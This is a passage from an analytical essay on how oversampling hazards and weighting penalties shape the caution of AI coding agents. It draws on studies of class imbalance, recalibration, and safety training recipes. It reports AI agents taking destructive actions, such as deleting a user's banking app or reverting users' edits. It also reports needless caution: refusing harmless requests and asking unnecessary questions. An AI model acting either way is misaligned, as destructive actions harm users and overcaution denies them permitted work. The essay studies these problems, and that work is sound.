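Autor and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, a network classified 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with none. They emphasised one disease at a time by 99 to 1, and in another test weighted every category by its rarity. In the second, an image model with 86 million parameters classified everyday pictures from two standard collections, and they emphasised the hardest category in each: cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They scaled the weights so that every version began with the same expected loss, and repeated each test five times.

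One version was trained with the weights, and the other was trained without them and had the formula applied to its outputs afterwards. The table gives averages over the five runs. A lower weighted loss is better. The decision score gives each correct label credit equal to its category's weight, so a higher score is better.

| Emphasis | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weights afterwards | Decision score: weights in training | Weights afterwards |
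|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rarer diseases | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower loss than weighted training in all seven tests, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. But the adjustment is essential. In the pneumonia test, a network trained without weights and left unadjusted did much worse than one trained with them.

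The final decisions differ much less than the losses. The 27% gain for cats comes with a decision score of 0.989 instead of 0.988, and the scores for enlarged hearts and infiltration show no difference. Improving a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. The gains may also be smaller for a yes-or-no choice like the coding agent's. Three of the same researchers had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found effects that were statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

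The weights also added no new patients. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 X-rays, and weighting made those same images count more in the loss. Developers who stage 5,000 new hazards give an agent new examples to learn from. The experiments are therefore evidence against putting a high penalty into the loss, but they don't show that new hazards wouldn't help.

### Counting the cost once

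Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, asked at which stage costs should be applied. They used nine public datasets on fraud, marketing, credit and service cancellations. The costs varied from case to case. For example, missing a fraudulent payment cost the amount of the payment, and investigating a payment cost 10. They trained three kinds of model, each with three objectives, then tried nine ways of setting the threshold.

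The main measure was savings relative to the cheaper of two blanket policies, such as investigating every payment or none. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the cheaper blanket policy. The table gives the neural networks' average savings for two of the thresholds.

| Training objective | Threshold set by costs | Threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore costs | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Weight each error by its cost | 0.13 | 0.40 |
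| Minimise expected cost directly | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The first two rows show that counting costs once gives about the same savings in either place, 0.41 in the threshold and 0.40 in the training weights. Ignoring costs gives 0.12. Counting them in both places gives only 0.13, because the weighted network already exaggerates the probability of the expensive category and the threshold then allows for the expense again. Recalibrating the weighted network's probabilities before applying the threshold brought its savings back to 0.36.

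Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that the threshold matters more than the training objective, and that a simple approach is to train without costs and add them afterwards. Logistic regression, their least flexible model, was an exception. Its savings were 0.36 with costs in the threshold only and 0.38 when it was trained to minimise expected cost. A model that can't fit the whole pattern has to make some errors, and training with costs moves them to cases where errors cost less.

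Researchers in decision-focused learning build on that idea by training a model directly on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions. A route planner, for example, gains nothing from accurate travel times on roads that no sensible route would use. According to a review, *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), Elmachtoub and Grigas found that such training led to better decisions than the usual approach in finding shortest paths, assigning tasks and choosing investments. This training can take a lot of computation, because many methods solve the planning problem repeatedly. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that computation in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*. The case for leaving costs until after training is therefore strongest when the model is flexible, data is plentiful and the decision is simple.

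### Risk estimates after rebalancing

Applying costs after training requires accurate probabilities, and oversampling distorts them. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this distortion in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours on or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression models to the original data and to versions with equal numbers of benign and malignant cases. They balanced the numbers by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones, or creating artificial malignant cases that blended the features of similar real ones.

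Balancing did not help the models tell malignant cases from benign ones. In every version, a random malignant case had a 79% or 80% chance of ranking above a random benign one. But the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of malignancy. The calibration intercept, which is the amount one must add to a model's log odds to make its predictions right on average, was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

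Elkan's theorem on base rates predicts this shift. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases, so balancing multiplied the odds of cancer by 4.2, and the intercept should be minus the logarithm of 4.2, or −1.44. The same calculation fits their simulations, in which they varied how common the outcome was:

| Share of cases with the outcome | Odds multiplier from balancing | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts in the simulations |
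|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

A balanced model would give a woman with a 20% risk of cancer an estimate of about 51%. Doctors who treated such estimates as true risks would send too many patients for specialist surgery. At thresholds of 30% and above, using the balanced models was worse than referring nobody.

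Balancing did make the models catch more cancers at a threshold of 50%, where the unbalanced models found only about 30%. Lowering the unbalanced models' threshold to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had much the same effect. With either method, the models found between 69% and 75% of cancers and correctly identified between 74% and 78% of benign tumours.

Because the shift is nearly the same for every patient, it is easy to undo. In the simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated the intercept on the original data, which brought it to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one scenario. In that scenario, discarding common cases had left about 50 patients to fit 24 predictors. They argue that balancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if it improves the model's ability to separate cases, which it didn't here. Other kinds of model may respond differently.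 According to the literature review in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, later researchers found that resampling could improve some machine-learning models' apparent ability to separate cases, though it often left them overestimating risk.

Developers can also correct for an enriched mix after training, by recalibrating the model's predictions. A model that predicts hazards could train on the enriched mix without importance weights, and developers would then divide its predicted odds of a hazard by 1,111. The model would learn from the extra hazard examples, and its corrected predictions would still match the real frequency.

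### Biased beliefs or cautious rules

Evolutionary psychologists have a similar dispute about people. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) defends error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours biases toward the less costly mistake. In its example, an animal sees something that may be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, running from a stick costs 1, and ignoring a snake costs up to 50. At 50, the animal should run even if what it sees is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes. The coding agent happens to face the same numbers in the enriched mix, where one case in ten is a hazard and the penalty is 50.

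Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. Under that definition, an animal that overestimates the number of snakes and one that knows the number but acts cautiously both count as believing a snake is there. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that holding a biased belief is different from behaving cautiously. Accurate beliefs and unequal costs are enough to produce cautious behaviour, so the theory adds something new only if it means that the beliefs themselves are wrong.

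*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) shows the difference with a bet that offers a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. If you accept, you will probably lose, but you don't have to misjudge the odds to take the bet.

McKay and Efferson also showed that we can't tell from behaviour which explanation is right. A person becomes more cautious if they think danger is more likely, if they think the harm is greater, or if they become more confident that the two mistakes differ in cost at all. Many combinations of these three beliefs produce the same choices, as they do for the coding agent.

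McKay and Efferson argue that evolution would need to distort beliefs, rather than rely on a cautious rule, only if something prevented the mind from forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. Johnson (2013) argues that humans did need evolved biases to behave adaptively. Fox (2024) proposes an intermediate position, in which people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they require, and experience and culture teach them the costs. A person who moved somewhere without venomous snakes could then relax, whereas an inherited bias would stay the same.

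The experimental evidence is thin. Efferson and colleagues varied the costs of two mistakes and also tried to trigger a suspected bias toward seeing deliberate agents behind events. Unequal costs changed people's choices, but the attempt to trigger the bias had no detectable effect. The experiment tested only one suspected bias, so others may still exist.

Better senses reduce the need for caution but don't always remove it. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a model in which keen senses and caution can evolve together. Herbivores on the African savanna, for instance, have keen senses, yet how readily they prepare to flee still depends on how vulnerable their species is. An agent that recognises dangerous databases well would still need a low threshold for caution with the ones it can't identify.

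### A hazard estimate for an agent

Developers could apply costs after training by placing a second model between the coding agent and the computer. This estimator would calculate the probability of a hazard from the task and the proposed command. If developers trained it on the enriched mix and divided its odds by 1,111, the estimated chance of a hazard would be 0.1% for the database called "main". The system would run the command if the penalty were 50, but would ask the user first if it were 5,000.

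The division requires the real hazard rate, so a wrong guess distorts the result just as it distorts importance weights, but the developers could revise the guess after release without retraining. Checking the probability estimates is harder because the threshold is so low. With a penalty of 5,000, it is about 0.02%, compared with 19% in the cancer study and the 1% implied by the X-ray weights. To check estimates near that threshold to within about 10%, the developers would need around 100 hazards, which would take about 500,000 similar cases to find.

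Adjusting the agent's own probabilities doesn't remove the need for the second model. A language-model policy gives the probability that it will run a command, not the probability that the command is dangerous. Suppose an agent trained on the enriched mix asks 99.9% of the time about "main", and just as often about a database whose true chance of being irreplaceable is 1 in 10. Dividing its odds of asking by 1,111 gives 47% in both cases. With a penalty of 50, it should always run the command in the first case and always ask in the second. The adjustment can't separate the two cases because the policy has learned what to do, and its probabilities no longer reflect how strong the evidence was.

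The developers could ask the language model to state a probability in words. But its training would have to reward honest estimates, and Bereket and Leskovec found that group normalisation can push such estimates towards 0 or 1.

It is also not obvious how to train an agent without costs. A classifier can learn to predict the right label regardless of how costly each mistake is, but an agent learns from a reward that combines costs and benefits. If the developers left harm out of the reward, the agent would learn that wiping databases is acceptable. They can apply costs after training only to the part of its behaviour that they can turn into a prediction.

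All the machine-learning experiments above involve one decision per case, and Autor and colleagues leave sequential and interactive tasks for future work. A rule that judges each command separately can go wrong over a long task. Suppose an agent has to delete 100 folders, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being irreplaceable. Deleting an irreplaceable folder carries a penalty of 5,000, and asking a question costs 1. The expected harm from each deletion is 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking, so an agent following the rule never asks. But the expected harm over the whole task is 50, and a single question about all 100 folders would have cost only 1. The agent would have to plan ahead to take this into account.

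A system that applies costs after training would also have to consider actions other than running the command and asking. A careful agent might list a database's contents, make a backup or test the command on a copy. An estimator can block a command, but it can't teach the agent these skills. The agent needs to practice them in situations where something is at stake, so its developers would still oversample hazards in its training.

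That practice would again make the agent ask too often, and an estimator that only blocks commands can't remove unnecessary questions. The system could answer some of them automatically by approving the command whenever the estimated risk is below the threshold. If the estimates are right, the user would then see only the questions that the costs justify.

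## What do the training mixes of language-model agents show?

Developers of language-model agents oversample dangerous examples, and some have published enough detail to compare their training with the coding agent's. Most of these examples are harmful requests, such as for help with a fraud, where the right response is to refuse rather than ask. The learning problem is still similar, because some requests are ambiguous cues that look the same whether their purpose is harmful or harmless.

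Four training recipes from 2026 are the most detailed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the safety training of a large general model, and *RUBAS* covers smaller agents that use tools. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to erode chat models' earlier safety training, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, mixed refusals into that fine-tuning. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate but risky, such as freeing up space on a full disk, so they come closest to hazards as defined here.

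| | Beam | RUBAS | DataRx | ToolEmu agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous share of the mix | 4.2% | 85% | 1% in the main tests | Practically all |
| Stated penalty | 1 | About 1 | None | None |
| Group-normalised advantages | Yes | Presumably (GRPO) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Correction to real frequencies | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Harmless look-alikes | One per five harmful tasks | Some, but not matched | None | None |
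| Measure of needless caution | Refusals of harmless requests | Only a general tool-use score | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Only a helpfulness score |

### How common harm is in training

Safety tasks made up 5% of Beam's training mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so harmful tasks were about 4.2% of the whole. The RUBAS mix was 85% harmful tasks, 10% "sensitive" tasks (legitimate but easy to get dangerously wrong), and 5% benign tasks.

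Neither recipe includes how often harmful requests occur in deployment, so k can't be calculated for either. But if harmful requests are equally common in both models' real use, their frequency cancels out of the ratio, and k is about 130 times as high for RUBAS as for Beam. For example, if 1 in 1,000 real requests were harmful, k would be about 43 for Beam and 5,700 for RUBAS.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the two mixes for ambiguous cues, where k can change the choice. Few of Beam's writing and document tasks resemble a suspicious-sounding request, so the model learns about such requests mainly from the safety tasks, where the odds of harm are 5 to 1. In RUBAS the odds are 5.7 to 1, or 8.5 to 1 if only the sensitive tasks resemble the harmful ones. A model may therefore learn similar odds for the same suspicious request from either mix, even though their hazardous shares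 differ by a factor of 20.

Filtering makes it harder to work out how often ambiguous tasks were harmful. Before reinforcement learning, Beam's developers dropped safety tasks that the model already handled reliably. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activations to rank refusals by how much they differed from the model's own response, then kept those that differed most. Both methods favour cases that the model gets wrong, many of which are probably ambiguous, so the published share of harmful tasks no longer shows the share among ambiguous ones.

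The share of safety examples is also a poor guide to their effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on seven ordinary tasks and found that harmful prompts then succeeded 20% of the time on average. Adding 1% of random examples from one public safety dataset cut this rate to 7.5%, but adding the same amount from another, noisier dataset raised it to 59%. When they used their own method to pick examples from the noisier dataset, the rate fell to 14%.

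### Rewards that leave out severity

In Beam's safety tasks, a judge model passes a response if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and fails it otherwise. Helping with a chemical weapon and refusing a harmless chemistry question receive the same penalty, as do all other mistakes of these two kinds, so the stated penalty is 1.

RUBAS has a more detailed reward, but with hardly more room to reflect how severe a harm is. It scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness, each from −1 to 1, and takes a weighted average. On harmful tasks, the choice of tools has a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 0. On benign tasks, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and everything else 0.5. These weights change which behaviour is rewarded, but the average runs from −1 to 1 on every task, though a small penalty for missing reasoning can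 lower the total further.

Both recipes therefore account for severity mainly through the mix rather than the reward. With two possible rewards and group normalisation, the implied penalty would be k alone, so severity isn't counted twice. But without a deployment frequency or an intended penalty, nobody can tell whether the mix adds the right amount of severity.

Beam's developers also found a formula that fits this account. They estimated how fast reinforcement learning changes the log odds of a behaviour as

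rate of change ≈ 2c × g × π(1 − π)

where π is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, c is a constant of the training recipe, and g is the behaviour's advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations within a group. A related formula for the reward itself, with c fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Because g is in standard deviations, the size of the penalty cancels here too when a group contains only two rewards.

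RUBAS kept the mix fixed and changed the reward. It tested two coarser rewards, one a simple rule about refusing and using tools, the other a safety classifier's verdict. With either one, GLM-4.7-Flash scored zero on a standard test of tool use in all three random seeds, mostly producing repetitive text or failing to call tools. With the full RUBAS reward, the same model scored 71.0, up from 68.4 before training, so an 85% harmful mix doesn't by itself make an agent useless.

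Smaller changes to the reward had smaller effects. Removing helpfulness from the reward for Qwen3-8B lowered its tool-use score from 79.5 to 77.4 and raised its safety score slightly. Removing the check on tool inputs raised the safety score from 84.1 to 90.3 and lowered the tool-use score to 75.7. These tests changed which behaviours earn reward, but none varied the size of the penalty for harm.

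### Needless caution

Beam's developers tested the model on requests at four levels of ambiguity. A "pivot" in the table means the model helped with a different, safer goal.

| Request | Desired response | Share of desired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Harmless but suspicious | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful but ambiguous | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

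The model failed on 12.3% of the clearly harmless requests and 29.2% of the suspicious ones. On 100,000 ordinary prompts from real users, it refused or pivoted only 3.4% of the time, which is typical of open-weight models. The needless caution was therefore concentrated on ambiguous requests. Oversampling would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary error, since any imperfect model makes more mistakes on ambiguous requests. To separate the two causes, the developers would have to train the same model on a mix with fewer harmful tasks.

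With the same data, increasing the teacher's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut needless refusals by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The larger model may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more likely to answer any request.

A rough calculation suggests that the larger teacher was both better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and less inclined to refuse. Suppose it scored like the released model, which failed 18.5% of harmless requests and refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful ones. The smaller teacher would then have failed about 36% of the harmless requests and passed about 92% of the harmful ones. In the standard signal detection model, moving only the cutoff far enough to halve the needless refusals would have reduced the pass rate on harmful requests to about 80%.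 The larger teacher's pass rate was near 89%, so its discrimination must have been better. But better discrimination with the same bias would have raised the pass rate above 92%, so the cutoff must have moved too. The mix and the reward were the same for both teachers, so neither can explain the difference in needless caution.

RUBAS has no comparable test. It cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the tool-use score fell from 83.7 to 79.5. Correct tool calls on routine tasks are weak evidence of how an agent handles a request that only looks dangerous.

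One of its examples shows what such a test might find. A user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Agents trained with most of the other methods listed the apps, then deleted a camera app and a banking app. The RUBAS agent asked the user which apps to remove, and the paper credits it with detecting the risk. But the agent didn't mention any risk in its written reasoning. It wrote that no tool can show the apps' sizes, but it never tried the search tool, which lists each app's memory use and when it was last used. Asking was safer than deleting a banking app, but a careful agent would have checked that information first and then asked a more useful question.

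Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics and varied the share of safety examples in the data. They measured how often harmful prompts succeeded and how often the models refused prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Versions that resisted harmful prompts better generally refused more harmless ones. But more safety data didn't always help. When the examples were chosen at random from the noisier safety dataset, the models became less safe as the share grew. Even with the cleaner dataset, a larger share sometimes made harmful prompts succeed more often.

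This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so it had no penalty and no advantages. The mix still affects the odds in the same way. If a model can't tell two kinds of prompt apart, it learns to refuse both at the rate found in the examples. The method selected only refusals of harmful prompts, so a cue found only in those examples would always be followed by a refusal. Including harmless look-alikes with normal answers would train the model to respond to them differently.

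Beam's training also produced needless questions, the coding agent's form of overcaution. In some tasks, a simulated user left out information that the agent had to ask for. After training on these tasks, the agent began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers kept the tasks and changed the reward for open-ended conversation, adding one grader that penalised unnecessary follow-ups and another that penalised asking for clarification instead of answering. Together, the graders reduced the unnecessary questions. In the coding example, this corresponds to raising the cost of asking, which lowers the implied penalty without changing the hazards.

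### Whether later training removes the caution

Developers would have less reason to correct for the bias early if a later stage of training removed it, and Beam provides some evidence that this can happen. After reinforcement learning, the developers combined its two teachers by distillation, in which a new model produces its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. Compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9% in relative terms, and refusals of harmful ones fell by 4.4%. If these changes compound with the earlier ones, the final model complied with harmless requests only about 1.6% less often than before reinforcement learning, and refused harmful ones about 3.5% more often.

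It isn't clear why the caution faded, even though the new model learned safety tasks only from the more cautious teacher. Some readiness to answer may have carried over from the other teacher, which supervised coding and mathematics.

Plaut tested the question more directly and got a different answer. Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of episodes, one better than the other. Before this training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity. When asked to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, one model guessed the new dose, but after safety training it asked what the dose should be.

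Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, scoring only how well they completed the task. The measure of how much safety survived was

persistence = [safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only] / [safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only]

A value of 1 means the second stage removed none of the gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. In this setting, caution was much easier to add than to remove. Its persistence averaged 0.84. When the order was reversed, helpfulness had a persistence of only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on how strongly training held the model to its starting point.

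If some of the caution was excessive, that part may also have persisted. The experiment can't separate excessive caution from justified caution, because ToolEmu pairs its tasks with lists of missing information and possible risks but has no harmless versions of them for comparison. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

The trained models mostly traded helpfulness for safety, or the reverse. Across all versions, gains in one score closely tracked losses in the other (R² = 0.77), and training on both at once gave another point on the same line. In signal detection terms, training seems to have shifted the models' cutoff more than it improved their discrimination. A better strategy was available. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts usually gets full marks on both scores, while one that only offers the user clear options gets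 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The training data included episodes from models that did well on both.

DPO also discards most of the information about severity. Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points out of 3, but each remaining pair recorded only which episode was better, so making the worst outcomes worse would not have made the agents more careful.

### Destructive actions in laboratory tests

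OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex describes training for hazards like the coding agent's. It warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can involve a command that destroys data. Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they found edits that a user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

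If leaving users' edits alone is always right in training, a reward like this can teach needless caution, because an agent that never reverts anything would earn full reward. Real users sometimes want an agent to undo their changes. Estimating k would also require knowing the share of training episodes with conflicting edits and how often users make such edits in real sessions.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol put the rate of destructive actions at 0.019% in internal simulation, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. An agent can destroy something valuable only in a hazard, so hazards must be at least as common as destructive actions. If the simulation resembles real use, hazards make up at least 0.019% of real cases, or about 1 in 5,300.

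For a training mix with 10% hazards, this means k is at most about 585, but it could be much lower. If the model avoids 99 of every 100 hazards, hazards make up 1.9% of cases and k is only about 6. Developers could narrow this range by counting the hazards in the simulation as well as the accidents. They would also need separate counts for each kind of hazard.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. Better judgement or a lower threshold for stopping to ask could explain this. Counting the unnecessary questions both models ask on harmless versions of the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

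### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these recipes varies both the hazard rate and the size of the penalty. An experiment that did would need an artificial workplace for the coding agent, where the researchers decide how often each database name conceals irreplaceable data. They would then know the deployment frequency exactly. If hazards made up 1% of deployment tasks, they could train agents on mixes with about 1%, 9% and 50% hazards, for a k of 1, 10 and 100. Combining each mix with three stated penalties gives nine versions, with these implied penalties if training maximises expected return:

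| Stated penalty | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Three versions of the agent have an implied penalty of 100, so they should ask about the same databases if extra samples and larger penalties are interchangeable. The researchers could check this with names whose true odds of hiding a hazard are 1/3, 1/30, 1/300 and 1/3,000. All three agents should ask about the first two names and run the command on the others. An agent with an implied penalty of 1,000 should also ask about the third.

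Each test case would be a matched pair with the same instruction, files and name, differing only in whether the data matters. The agent can't see that difference, so it should ask equally often in both. If it doesn't, some detail reveals whether the data matters, and the cue isn't ambiguous. The test databases should also be new to the agent, so it can't rely on memorised examples.

The researchers would train all nine versions twice, with and without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. With the division, the agents in each column should behave alike, whatever their stated penalties.

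To separate the bias from the benefit of extra practice, the researchers could train three more agents on the 50% mix, one for each penalty, with full importance weights and no division. These agents would see as many hazards as their unweighted counterparts, but the weights would make the hazards count at their true frequency. Any difference between the weighted and unweighted agents would come from the bias, while any advantage over the agents trained on 1% hazards would come from practice. The test would also need to include clearly recognisable hazards, since practice should help most with those.

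That makes 21 versions, or 63 training runs with three random seeds per version. A RUBAS run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs and produced roughly 56,000 rollouts. At that speed, the whole experiment would take about nine days on eight GPUs. The agents trained on 1% hazards might need longer runs, because at eight rollouts per task, a run of that length would include only about 70 hazardous tasks.
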